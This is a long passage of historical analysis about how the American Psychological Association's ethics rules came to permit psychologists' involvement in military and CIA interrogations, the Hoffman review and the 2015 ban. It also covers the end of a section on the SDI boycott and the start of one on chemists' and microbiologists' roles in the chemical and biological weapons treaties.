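The pledge was only one of their reasons. They also had the laboratory scientists' letter, the APS study and a report by two senators. The report, based on interviews with SDI researchers, found that an early system would stop at most 16 per cent of Soviet warheads. Some members of Congress also wanted to restrict testing of the weapons. A congressional aide who worked on SDI told Science for the People that he could not separate the boycott's effect from the rest, "but it all adds up". The pledge may also have had some indirect influence, since the laboratory scientists began their letter a year after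 it and had considered a pledge of their own.

The boycott is less likely to have worked by changing public opinion. When Gronlund spoke at a conference of almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott.

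## How psychologists' ethics rules came to permit interrogation work

The Pentagon is one of the largest employers of psychologists in the United States. In June 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA), most of whose members worked for the Pentagon, concluded that psychologists could ethically help to interrogate prisoners. Lawyers hired by the APA later found that APA officials had secretly worked with Pentagon officials to keep the rules loose (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, *Independent Review Report*, 2015). Some of the psychologists named in the report have been suing over it since 2017.

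### What psychologists did in interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques". These included waterboarding, stress positions and sleep deprivation, and were meant to break a prisoner's will so that he would answer questions. The secretary of defense approved a similar list for the military that did not include waterboarding.

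The psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen helped develop the CIA's interrogation techniques and, as contractors, used them on prisoners. They had taught at the military's SERE schools, where American personnel learn to resist interrogation if captured. Mitchell later described on television how he decided whether to pour water over a blindfolded man's face for 10, 20 or 40 seconds.

Military psychologists mostly advised on interrogations. At Guantánamo Bay they served in Behavioral Science Consultation Teams, which supported interrogations and the running of the camp. They watched interrogations and suggested ways to get prisoners to cooperate. In November 2004 The New York Times described a leaked Red Cross report alleging that psychologists there had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture".

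The profession's approval was useful to the government partly for legal reasons. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that causing psychological harm was not torture unless the interrogator intended severe mental pain, and that he could show he lacked this intent by "consulting with experts". A psychologist's advice might therefore protect an interrogator from prosecution. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that APA officials were thinking of this protection, and could not tell whether anyone in the government was.

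There is better evidence that the CIA cared about the APA's code of ethics. Around late 2002, Terrence DeMay, the head of the CIA's medical office, complained about Mitchell's part in interrogations. The agency asked for an ethics opinion from Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist who had worked for it for years. Gravitz wrote in February 2003 that psychologists also had an obligation to the nation and should apply the APA's code flexibly. His opinion satisfied the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, and Mitchell continued his work. A stricter code would have made that opinion harder to write, though the CIA might have kept asking until it found someone willing to write it.

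Gravitz also noted that the CIA required its psychologists to hold licences. Some licensing boards, such as California's, apply the APA's code, so a psychologist who broke an APA rule against interrogation work could in principle have lost her licence.

The military psychologists grew more worried after April 2004, when the press revealed that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They feared their profession would declare interrogation work unethical, and some pressed the APA to say it wasn't.

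### The 2002 change to Standard 1.02

Standard 1.02 of the APA's ethics code covered conflicts between members' ethical duties and the law. It required members to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict, but gave no guidance if they failed. In 2002 the APA revised the standard to allow members to follow the "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority" if the conflict persisted. The APA understood "other governing legal authority" to include military orders.

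Critics called this a "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who argued that they had only followed orders. Some alleged that the APA had written it to help the government with interrogations.

A 14-member task force under the psychologist Celia Fisher proposed the change to the ethics code in October 2000, nearly a year before the September 11 attacks, so the proposal was not a response to them. The task force's members were thinking mostly about patients' records. If a court in a custody case demanded a therapist's notes, she had to breach her patient's confidence or risk punishment for contempt. A military psychologist who refused an order to hand over a file could face a court martial. Therapists and military psychologists both wanted the code to state clearly that they could comply.

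But the new wording did not distinguish between handing over a file and helping to hurt a prisoner. Fisher's group had discussed the Nuremberg defence while revising a closely related rule on employers' demands, yet apparently nobody raised it in connection with Standard 1.02. In February 2002 a military psychologist asked whether the code covered colleagues who helped police interrogators "break down" a suspect. Fisher replied that specific guidance on such dilemmas was "beyond the scope of the code".

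The loophole in the standard began as an oversight, but from 2005 APA officials kept it open on purpose, which is harder to excuse. In August 2005 the APA's Council of Representatives, which normally makes APA policy, asked the ethics committee to consider limiting the standard to conduct "consistent with basic principles of human rights". This phrase already appeared in the code's introduction, which wasn't binding. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, drafted the committee's refusal and then obstructed the change for four years, at times with help from military psychologists. In February 2010 the APA finally barred members from using the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights".

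### Choosing the PENS task force

Gerald Koocher, the APA's president-elect, suggested a task force on interrogations soon after the story about the Red Cross appeared. He was partly reacting to the threat that a human-rights group within the APA would ask the Council for a resolution against the military psychologists. The board created the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security, or PENS, in February 2005.

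The APA's staff had drawn up a list of ten members, four of whom worked for the military or the Pentagon. The board set this list aside and invited nominations. It received 111, about 70 per cent of them for people outside the military and government.

The day before the selection committee met, Behnke received a letter about whom to appoint from Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. Her letter and a binder of nominations were the only outside documents the committee had. Dunivin had named five of the six people the committee chose from the Pentagon. The six included Morgan Banks, a senior psychologist in the Army's Special Operations Command, and Larry James, who had held Dunivin's post at Guantánamo before her.

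The chair had no vote, so only three voting members came from outside the Pentagon: Jean Maria Arrigo, Nina Thomas and Michael Wessells. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, who ran the APA's most influential department, attended as an observer and argued forcefully for the military psychologists' side. The APA did not disclose his conflict of interest. When Arrigo suggested inviting the American Medical Association's ethicist as another observer, the organisers ignored her.

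### How the task force wrote its report

Banks and Dunivin had already drafted an Army policy requiring interrogations to be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Banks proposed this formula on the task force's mailing list before the meeting. The chair then recommended it in an email Behnke had written for her.

The task force met in the APA's boardroom from 24 to 26 June 2005, and Behnke drafted its report during the meeting. Wessells, an expert on protecting children in war zones, tried twice to make the report stricter.

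On the first day he wanted the APA to adopt the Geneva Conventions' standards for treating prisoners, because the Bush administration had defined torture so narrowly. The Pentagon's members said they could not publicly oppose their own government, and Koocher called international law a "distraction". An officer may well be unable to endorse such a rule, but that was a reason to appoint fewer officers and didn't show that the rule was wrong for psychologists.

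On the second day Wessells asked for specific limits on techniques. In his draft that morning, Behnke told psychologists not to advise on methods that would cause psychological distress, unless they had a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Almost any interrogation of a suspected terrorist would have met that condition. Banks objected even to this and wrote out a replacement by hand, asking psychologists only to be "mindful" that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

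The final report's 12 guidelines barred psychologists from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but the task force did not define these terms in any detail. It adopted Banks's formula and left out the code's principle that psychologists should "do no harm". At Banks's request, it let psychologists who advised interrogators see prisoners' medical records, as long as they did not use the records to harm the prisoners' safety or well-being.

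The report did set some limits. The task force rejected a CIA psychologist's argument that the APA's code should not apply to interrogations, and it barred psychologists from treating prisoners whose interrogations they were advising on. The task force's Pentagon members objected to neither decision.

Wessells, Arrigo and Thomas accepted the report, and the APA's defenders have often cited their approval. But the three outsiders were badly outnumbered, and Behnke had told them that the report was only a first step. He promised Wessells a casebook within four to six months showing what the limits were. After six months nothing had happened, and Wessells resigned. In 2011 Behnke finally produced a 30-page document, which he planned to post "quietly, very quietly" on the APA's website. All three outsiders acknowledged that a formal dissent in 2005 might have made a difference.

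### Five days from report to policy

The task force finished on Sunday 26 June. The Council was due to meet about six weeks later and could have debated the report then. But the APA was getting bad press, and the Pentagon wanted the report quickly. An APA employee wrote that an assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would be waiting for it by the fax machine.

Ron Levant, the APA's president, asked the board to declare an emergency because psychology was "getting pretty well trashed in the media". One long-serving executive could remember only one earlier emergency, over an interest rate. By Friday 1 July the directors had adopted the report as APA policy by email, without a meeting or a telephone call.

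The vote may not have been valid. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the law in Washington required every director to consent in writing to a decision made without a meeting, but they found votes from only 11 of the 12.

### What the Pentagon did next

In June 2006 the Pentagon issued an instruction under which psychiatrists would ordinarily advise on interrogations only if no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the official responsible, told reporters that the American Psychological Association's "clear support" had influenced the decision, and that the American Psychiatric Association had not been similarly supportive.

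The psychiatrists' reluctance therefore kept many of them out of the work, but the work continued because the Pentagon could turn to psychologists instead. Hoffman and colleagues think the Pentagon might have changed its policy if the APA had taken a stand along with the other health associations. That is plausible, since the Pentagon would have had few other experts to ask, but the APA never took such a stand.

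Some members of the Council kept pressing for a ban on psychologists' involvement in interrogations at Guantánamo and similar sites. Behnke rarely opposed them openly. He offered to help with their drafts, removed passages that would trouble the Pentagon, and urged them to involve military psychologists for the sake of consensus. He also took an interest in where people sat at lunch during Council meetings. Meanwhile, he checked the wording of the drafts with Banks and ghost-wrote letters of opposition for prominent Pentagon psychologists.

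The Council passed resolutions in 2006 and 2007 that added some restrictions, but these were unenforceable and much milder than they would have been without Behnke. The leadership lost a member ballot on the subject in 2008, and the Council voted for a ban in 2015.

From 2006 Behnke also taught ethics on the Army's training course for interrogation psychologists. The Pentagon paid $1,250 to $5,000 per class, and most of the money seems to have gone to the APA, though these sums were trivial for an association of more than 120,000 members. Behnke's supervisor knew about the lectures, but the board did not. Behnke and Dunivin agreed to describe the course vaguely in his annual reports, which matters more than the payments.

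### The Hoffman review

The APA's board commissioned the review in November 2014, after the journalist James Risen published a book accusing the association of working with the government on interrogations. The board asked whether APA officials had colluded with the government "to support torture".

David Hoffman of the law firm Sidley Austin led a team of six lawyers, who spent nearly eight months reviewing over 50,000 documents and interviewing 148 people. The most important documents were the APA's old emails. The team had no power to compel witnesses and no security clearances, so they could see much more of the APA's side of the story than the government's. The APA published their 542-page report in July 2015, and the lawyers issued a corrected version that September.

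Hoffman and colleagues concluded that APA officials, chiefly Behnke, had colluded with Pentagon officials, chiefly Banks, to keep the APA's rules from restricting interrogators more than the Pentagon's own rules did. The lawyers called this collusion because it was secret and the APA presented the result as its independent ethical judgment.

The lawyers concluded that APA officials acted mainly to please the Pentagon. The officials also wanted better publicity and did not want to restrict a growing field of work for psychologists. The lawyers found many emails about public relations but little discussion of what would be right.

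The Hoffman report did not find that APA officials knew of the enhanced interrogation programme or intended to support torture, or that the CIA had influenced the PENS task force. The APA's main contact at the CIA had retired two months before the task force met. But the investigators thought that APA officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and had deliberately avoided finding out more. They conceded that the facts would have been very hard to confirm because the information was classified.

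The evidence of secret coordination is very strong. Behnke regularly sent Banks the APA's statements for approval before releasing them, and told him in one email that "discretion about prior review is essential". The evidence about motives is somewhat weaker, because people seldom write down that they want to please a benefactor, but internal discussions from the time show that the officials working on PENS wanted a better relationship with the Pentagon.

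### The rebuttals

The Society for Military Psychology, an APA division, lists the main rebuttals on its web page *The Hoffman Report*. In October 2015 Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman called the review "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief". Their most serious charge was that it omitted "the very restrictive Department of Defense guidelines" that governed military interrogations when PENS met. If Pentagon policy already forbade abuse, the APA would not have permitted abuse by matching its rules to that policy.

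The division's task force questioned whether the review, which cost almost $5 million, was accurate and complete. Another psychologist, Richard Kilburg, argued that the lawyers had attributed motives to people and misrepresented their interviews. This complaint was difficult to check because the APA refused to let the four see the interview notes.

The charge about the guidelines bears on what APA officials believed. If they had good reason to think the Pentagon had stopped abuse, it is less fair to accuse them of ignoring the danger. The charge doesn't explain why Behnke concealed his dealings with Banks.

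Critics answer that Pentagon policy was not restrictive enough. Wessells had argued at the PENS meeting that the Pentagon's standards fell short of international law. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon's guidance consisted of general principles and did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. Banks told them that making a prisoner hold a push-up position might be acceptable, and ten years after PENS he still would not rule out stress positions or sleep deprivation.

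The critics have the stronger argument. If the guidelines were as strict as Banks and his colleagues claimed, the Pentagon would have lost little by letting the APA spell out the same prohibitions. An officer might still have preferred to avoid fixed rules from an outside body because his superiors could change their own, but in that case the purpose of the vague wording was to leave the Pentagon free to change its own rules.

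Banks and Behnke's stronger defence was that psychologists made interrogations safer. People with complete control over others tend to treat them more and more harshly, as Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment suggested. SERE schools use psychologists to watch for this "behavioral drift" in their instructors, and Banks thought psychologists could do the same at Guantánamo.

This might have worked with some psychologists. But in the PENS report, the task force also expected them to help make interrogations effective, though it could have limited them to monitoring safety. A psychologist under pressure to get information from a prisoner has a reason not to stop the interrogator. SERE instructors are under no such pressure, because their prisoners are volunteers and nobody's life depends on the answers.

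In 2016 the APA rehired Hoffman to consider the questions about Pentagon policy. Former chairs of its ethics committee reasonably objected that he had a conflict of interest, since he would be reviewing his own work. In April 2019 the military psychologists' division was still asking the APA's board for a substantive reply.

### The defamation suit

Banks, Dunivin and James sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation in Washington. Behnke and Newman were also plaintiffs at first. The trial judge dismissed the case under the city's Anti-SLAPP Act. Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act* explains that this law protects people who speak on public issues from meritless lawsuits. A plaintiff must produce evidence early that he is likely to win, usually before he can demand documents from the other side. The judge also treated the psychologists as public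 officials, who must prove that the defendants knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

A panel of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in 2023 and struck down part of the Act. The full court set that decision aside and unanimously upheld the Act in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), though it called the question close.

On 15 May 2026 a panel again reversed the dismissal. It sent the case back so that the parties could gather evidence, according to TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports the defendants. The defendants then asked the full court to hear the case a second time. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief supporting the defendants on 18 June, according to its running account of the case, *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023).

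After nearly nine years, the courts had mostly considered whether the Act was valid, whether the plaintiffs were public officials, and whether emailing a link to the report counted as republishing it. They had not decided whether the review was accurate.

### Why the APA wrote rules to suit the Pentagon

The Pentagon benefited psychologists in general. It gave them jobs and millions of dollars in grants and contracts, and in the 1990s it trained about ten of them to prescribe psychiatric drugs. The APA had long wanted psychologists to have that right so that they could compete better with psychiatrists. The lawyers did not find that the APA received substantial payments from the Pentagon in this period, or that a particular grant or contract had motivated the APA.

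In 2005 the Pentagon was deciding how far psychologists and psychiatrists could take part in interrogations. The American Psychological Association wanted psychologists to have the leading role, and a strict ethics rule might have given that role to psychiatrists instead.

The APA had defied the Pentagon before. From 1991 to 2004 it refused military advertisements in its publications because the armed forces discriminated against gay men and lesbians. The Pentagon began its prescribing programme also in 1991, so the APA could evidently oppose the Pentagon without losing all its support. But refusing advertisements did not threaten military psychologists' jobs the way a ban on interrogation work would have.

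Other factors also made the APA lenient. Many Americans wanted to help their government after the attacks of 2001. The APA's leaders had decided in the 1990s that their ethics programme was too harsh on members, and hired Behnke to make it more educational. The marriage between Newman and Dunivin gave the Pentagon an unusually direct connection to the APA's management. The wish to please the Pentagon explains why the APA's ethics director asked an Army psychologist to approve its public statements. These other factors don't explain that, though they may explain why the APA's rules were mild.

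When the American Anthropological Association condemned the Human Terrain System, it had much less to lose than the American Psychological Association (APA), because the Army employed few anthropologists. The APA's opinion mattered more to the Pentagon, which wanted psychologists in particular, but so many psychologists depended on the Pentagon that the APA was reluctant to oppose it.

A code of ethics can help members refuse work, but the PENS report probably made refusing harder. The Pentagon included the report's full text in its policy on interrogation advisers, and the 2013 version still contained it. A military psychologist who thought the work was unethical would have found her association's approval of it in the policy she had to follow.

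## The psychologists' 2015 ban and what it changed

The American Psychological Association (APA) banned its members from national security interrogations in August 2015, a month after the Hoffman review exposed APA officials' dealings with the Pentagon. That December the military withdrew psychologists from most of their work with prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. APA members had already voted in 2008 to keep psychologists out of places like Guantánamo, but the psychologists had stayed.

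### The 2008 ballot

Opponents of interrogation work had forced a member ballot by petition. Their resolution barred psychologists from working anywhere that held people "outside of, or in violation of" international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for the prisoners or for an independent group protecting human rights. The preamble, quoted in JURIST's *US psychologist group bars participation in military interrogations* (2008), cited UN investigators who had found treatment equivalent to torture at Guantánamo, in interrogations supervised by teams that included psychologists. The blogger Valtin (2008) pointed out that a footnote let military psychologists continue treating soldiers.

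Democracy Now! (2008) reported that nearly 60 per cent of voters supported the resolution, on the largest turnout in the APA's history. Officials first suggested that they might take up to a year to put it into effect. Then the APA's president, Alan Kazdin, wrote to President Bush that the new policy prohibited "any involvement in interrogations" at unlawful detention sites.

Kazdin's letter made the policy sound stronger than it was. The APA disciplines members for breaking the numbered standards in its ethics code, which the ballot had not changed. The resolution also did not specify who would decide whether a site was unlawful. Its preamble mentioned Guantánamo, but the rule itself named no sites, so a psychologist at the camp could argue that her government considered it legal.

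The APA's leaders could have fixed both problems by asking the Council of Representatives to write the rule into the code and name the sites, but they were in no hurry. Behnke was still obstructing the much smaller change to the code's standard on obeying orders. A critic later complained in Truthout that the leadership had taken no concerted action on the ballot and that psychologists were still working at the American prison at Bagram in Afghanistan.

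### What the Council banned

The Council voted for the ban in Toronto on 7 August 2015. The American Psychological Association's press release that day, *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015), reported a vote of 156 to 1, with seven abstentions and one recusal. A letter from the American Psychological Association (2015) a week later reported 157 to 1, with six abstentions. KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015) identified the one opponent as Larry James, a former Guantánamo psychologist who had served on the PENS task force.

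The American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015) forbids psychologists to "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" a national security interrogation. That term covers the questioning of any prisoner in the custody of the military, the intelligence agencies or the Department of Homeland Security, including questioning by their contractors. Psychologists also may not advise on conditions of confinement that might make such an interrogation easier. By barring them even from the room, the Council rejected Morgan Banks's argument that they should watch interrogators to keep prisoners safe.

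The Council also revived the 2008 rule on unlawful sites and relied on UN bodies to identify them, so psychologists could no longer decide for themselves whether the sites where they worked were lawful. The Council listed Guantánamo, secret "black sites", ships in international waters, and places where other governments had jurisdiction over the interrogations.

The Council made several exceptions. Psychologists may assist with police interrogations in the United States if the suspect has full constitutional rights, including the right to a lawyer. They may also treat American troops anywhere and advise on general policy for humane questioning, but not on a particular interrogation or prison.

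The Council also changed the APA's definition of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Since 2006 the definition had depended on the US Constitution, which gave little if any protection to foreigners in American custody abroad. The Council adopted the UN's definition instead and required members to follow the highest standard whenever legal standards conflicted.

Finally, the Council instructed the APA to write to the President, the defense secretary and other officials, asking them to withdraw psychologists from interrogations and offer those at prohibited sites a posting elsewhere. The request was meant to protect psychologists from the consequences of violating "their obligations under the APA Ethics Code". That phrase overstated what the code required. The ban cited the code's principle of doing no harm, but the code's principles are ideals that the APA cannot enforce, and the Council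 had not added the ban to the enforceable standards.

### The withdrawal from Guantánamo

In mid-December General John Kelly, whose Southern Command oversaw Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to stop a wide range of work with prisoners. The camp had about six psychologists at a time. They stopped watching interviews with prisoners and giving the military feedback on prisoners' behaviour, according to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*. They also left the psychiatric ward and a programme that helped prisoners to socialise, but continued to treat American troops.

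Kelly's spokeswoman said that the psychologists were volunteers who had to follow their profession's ethical guidelines, and that the general would "not jeopardize them losing their credentials". Many states use the APA's ethics code when licensing psychologists.

The Pentagon's civilian leaders were unhappy with the ban. Brad Carson, the acting head of personnel, made an "urgent request" to speak to the APA. He was mainly concerned that military psychologists could no longer treat the prisoners. Ellen Garrison, an APA policy adviser who was on the call, said she told him that the association would not change its policy to suit the Pentagon.

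In January 2016 Carson wrote to the APA asking it to reconsider its "blanket prohibition", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016). ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations* reports that he warned of difficulty in recruiting and keeping good psychologists. He also asked the APA to confirm that its views were "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate", evidently because the ban wasn't in the enforceable part of the code.

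In a statement quoted by BioEdge, the Pentagon also argued that nobody could foresee what future wars would be like, and that a code for psychologists had to fit all of them. But the Council had pointed out in its resolution that the law was unpredictable too. A later president or Congress could rescind the laws and orders that protected prisoners, so the APA's rules should not depend on them. The Council's argument seems better, because prisoners most need the APA's rules when the government withdraws its own protections.

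### Whether psychologists' licences were in danger

Kelly acted as though a psychologist could lose her licence for breaking the ban, but the history of complaints over earlier interrogations suggests that this was unlikely.

The best-documented case concerned John Leso, an Army psychologist who took part in the interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani, a suspected September 11 plotter, at Guantánamo. His accusers said he had helped develop a plan of coercive techniques that included sleep deprivation and isolation. The psychologist Trudy Bond complained to the APA on 15 April 2007, according to the Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Coalition Responds to APA Leso Decision*. More than six years later, the APA closed the case without rebuking him, as Ackerman (2014) revealed in *U.S. Psychology Body Declines to Rebuke Member in Guantánamo Torture Case*.

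The American Psychological Association (APA) formally found "no cause for action". After the decision became public, the APA's board asked for a briefing on how the ethics committee had reached it. Such cases are normally confidential, but the board commented on this one in its *Statement by the APA Board of Directors* (2014). One of the APA's divisions, the Society for the Study of Peace, Conflict and Violence (2014), complained that the ethics office had closed the case without sending it to the full ethics committee. Hoffman and colleagues later concluded that the office had improperly handled complaints against prominent national security psychologists in an attempt to protect them.

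A second psychologist, Steven Reisner, complained about Leso to New York's licensing authorities in July 2010. They refused to investigate, saying they had no jurisdiction, according to Courthouse News. Reisner sued to make them investigate. *Court Shrinks From Probe of Gitmo Psychologist* (Klasfeld, 2011) reports that Justice Saliann Scarpulla told him at a hearing, "My sensibility is with you," but added that she didn't think the law was. She ruled that August that he had no standing to force an investigation. The New York Times (2011) reported her view that state law did not guarantee a formal investigation of every complaint.

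Complaints against Larry James and James Mitchell also failed. Louisiana's board told Bond that her complaint against James had come too late, and Ohio's board declined to take formal action against him. Texas's board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell, who had helped design the CIA's techniques, for lack of evidence. The APA had publicly supported that complaint but could not discipline Mitchell itself because he was no longer a member.

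Most of these cases ended before anyone ruled on whether the psychologist had behaved ethically. Much of the evidence was secret, and the people with the strongest grievance were in prison. A board that heard such a case would also have had to consider the APA's code, which until 2010 let psychologists obey orders that conflicted with their ethical duties.

### Why the military complied anyway

The 2015 ban was at least clearer than the rules that applied to Leso. A psychologist at Guantánamo could no longer claim that she hadn't known the rules, and the APA had told the defense secretary in writing that she would be violating its code. Even a small risk to her licence might worry a volunteer who planned to return to civilian practice. Kelly could remove that risk easily, since he was moving only a handful of people.

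The military also no longer needed psychologists for interrogations at Guantánamo, so the ban was a much smaller problem for the Pentagon than it would have been in 2003. President Obama had ended the harsh interrogation programmes in 2009. Kelly's spokeswoman said that by late 2015 there were no interrogations at the camp, only voluntary interviews when a prisoner asked to talk.

Publicity probably helped as well. The 2008 ballot had covered much the same sites, but it came before the Hoffman review had embarrassed both the APA and the Pentagon. The APA named Guantánamo, wrote to the government and suffered a scandal within a few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

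Still, the ban almost certainly caused the withdrawal. Kelly's command cited it as the reason, his order matched its terms, and senior Pentagon officials then tried to get the APA to change it. They would have had little reason to do so if the military had wanted to remove the psychologists anyway. The effect outside Guantánamo is less clear. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an FBI-led unit that questioned terrorism suspects overseas and employed psychologists, was worried enough to arrange a meeting with the APA.

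### The psychiatrists' and physicians' rules

Two medical associations had ruled against interrogation work nine years before the psychologists did. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association declared that "no psychiatrist should participate directly in the interrogation of persons held in custody" (quoted in *Detainee Interrogations, Physicians, & Psychologists*). The rule applied to civilian police as well as the military, making it stricter in this respect than the American Psychological Association's later ban. According to a letter in *Psychiatric Times*, psychiatrists were to stay out even when the purpose was to identify people planning violence, whereas the American Psychological Association considered it ethical for psychologists to help prevent such violence.

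The American Medical Association told doctors that year not to conduct, take part in or monitor interrogations, according to a summary by Psychologists for Peace, an Australian group. By treating monitoring as direct participation, the association rejected the safety argument that military psychologists were using to defend their own role.

On 6 June 2006, within weeks of the psychiatrists' decision, the Pentagon announced its switch to psychologists as interrogation advisers, according to Psychiatry Online's *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006). In December 2015, psychiatrists, nurses and Navy medical corpsmen in turn replaced the psychologists in treating Guantánamo's prisoners. This was consistent with the psychiatrists' rule, which covered interrogation, not medical care. The prisoners kept some mental health care, though a corpsman is a poor substitute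 for a psychologist if a prisoner needs long-term therapy.

### Attempts to relax the ban

The prohibition on treating prisoners was the weakest part of the ban because it could hurt the people the APA wanted to protect. At its August 2016 meeting, the Council considered letting military psychologists treat prisoners again but postponed the decision. The Colorado Independent's *Do No Harm* (2016) described the association as "wavering". At the same meeting, the Council added a prohibition on torture to the ethics code's standard on avoiding harm, according to Carll, who reported on it for an APA division. This made torture an enforceable offence under the code, but the Council left the broader ban on interrogation work outside it.

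The military psychologists' division tried again in August 2018, with the support of the APA's board. It argued that the Geneva Conventions entitled the roughly 40 prisoners still at Guantánamo to mental health care, and that the proposal did not involve interrogation. President Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, and opponents feared that psychologists who returned as therapists would end up assisting interrogators again. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2018), rights groups urged the APA to keep the existing rule, which they thought supported independent care for prisoners.

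The Intercept (2018) noted that psychologists could already treat prisoners if they worked directly for them or for a human rights organisation. This exception helps only if the military lets the outside therapist in. But a prisoner may have good reason not to confide in a therapist who works for the people holding him, especially since the PENS report had let interrogation advisers see prisoners' medical records. The opponents' concern about trust was a stronger objection than their fear of a return to harsh interrogations, because the Council could have allowed treatment while keeping the ban on assisting interrogators.

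When the division realised it might lose, it tried to send the proposal to a working group. The Council refused by 95 votes to 76. It then went into closed session, partly because one military psychologist said she did not have permission to speak in front of reporters. According to BuzzFeed News' *In A Shocking Vote, Psychologists Reject Plan*, the Council rejected the proposal by 105 votes to 57, with 15 abstentions.

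### Operational psychology and the new code

Operational psychologists apply psychology to military, intelligence and police work instead of treating patients. They may, for example, assess recruits for risky jobs or advise on investigations. In August 2023 the Council approved guidelines for them by a two-thirds vote. SIOP (2023), the society for industrial and organisational psychologists, reported that some Council members had raised past abuses and doubted that the guidelines gave enough ethical guidance.

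Eidelson (2023), in *The American Psychological Association Takes Another Step—Backward*, objected that the guidelines omitted the APA's restrictions on interrogations and detention sites, which were still in force. He and other critics had asked the task force to include them, but its chairman had refused. All 12 members of the task force had worked for the Pentagon, for the CIA or in law enforcement. Eidelson has long opposed this kind of work, but the omission is hard to defend, because guidelines on national security work should include the association's rules on which of that work is forbidden.

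The guidelines left the ban in place and are not enforceable. They expire at the end of 2028, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

The APA is also rewriting its whole code of ethics. The December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (American Psychological Association, 2024), keeps the enforceable ban on torture and bars psychologists from using the law to justify human rights violations. Its standards on professional responsibility do not mention national security interrogations. Under those standards, psychologists' decisions "do not constitute harm" merely because some people suffer negative outcomes. An interrogation adviser could try to cite that wording in her defence, though it would not excuse torture.

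The public comment period on the new standards ended in March 2025, but the August 2026 convention programme in the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents* still referred to a "current draft". The American Psychological Association's *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights* (2026) lists a resolution on human rights and free speech but no change to the interrogation ban. Adding the ban to the new standards would let licensing boards enforce it against many psychologists who are not APA members.

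## Chemists, microbiologists and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons

A licensing board can enforce psychologists' ethics rules because the law requires it to. With chemical and biological weapons, governments went further and banned the work itself by treaty. The American societies whose members knew most about these weapons did little to bring about the bans. The chemists' society helped keep the United States out of the first treaty for half a century. The microbiologists' society advised the Army's germ-weapons laboratory until 1968, the year before President Nixon gave up germ weapons.

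### The chemists' campaign against the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Countries could still develop and stockpile such weapons, and use them in reprisal. American delegates had pressed for the ban on gas, and the Senate had approved a similar one in 1922 by 72 votes to none.

The American Chemical Society (ACS) publicly opposed the Protocol within two months. The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925) reported that more than a thousand members, meeting in Los Angeles, had called the ban "a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States".

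They called the ban a menace to humanity because they thought gas was more humane than bullets and shells. British Army figures suggested that only about 3 per cent of gas casualties had died. Historians now dispute those figures, and doctors in the 1920s knew little about the lasting damage to survivors. The figures also covered soldiers, many of whom had masks, whereas League of Nations experts were already worrying about aircraft dropping gas on cities.

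The chemists also predicted that countries would ignore the ban in wartime, and said that ratifying it would hamper defence research. These arguments are fairly consistent, since a government that expects its enemies to cheat needs to prepare, and Congress is less likely to pay for preparations for a kind of war that the country has renounced.

The prediction was mostly wrong. Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, notes that Britain, France and Germany promised one another in 1939 to abide by the Protocol, and none of them used gas on the battlefield. Italy had used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Geneva Protocol on CBW*. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation probably did much to restrain the European powers, which partly supports the chemists' case for preparedness. Meselson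 agrees that this fear mattered, but argues that the Protocol gave both sides a clear limit to observe.

The society had close ties to the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, in which at least 500 ACS members had served during the First World War. The Service was now struggling to survive in peacetime, and its leaders were running a publicity campaign to persuade Americans that gas was no crueller than other weapons, as History News Network describes. Many chemists no doubt believed this, but they were also defending former colleagues and a source of research money.

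Edgar Fahs Smith, a former ACS president, visited President Coolidge to argue against the Protocol, and the society lobbied every senator. The Senate debated the treaty in December 1926 but never voted on it, apparently because its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority they needed.

The chemists were only partly responsible for this. Meselson names the American Legion, parts of the chemical industry and the Chemical Warfare Service as fellow organisers of the opposition. A history published by NTI, an arms-control group, blames lobbying by the service and the industry. The Coolidge administration also did almost nothing to prepare its case, because it expected the Senate to consent as readily as it had in 1922. The society's main contribution was probably its scientific authority. Senators might well have discounted the claim that gas was humane if they had heard it only from officers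 whose jobs depended on gas.

### The microbiologists' committee at Fort Detrick

The Army opened its main biological-weapons laboratory at Detrick, Maryland, in 1943, and microbiologists ran much of it. Their professional society was the Society of American Bacteriologists, which became the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) in 1961. Half of its presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection to biological-weapons research, according to Vogel's *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (2021).

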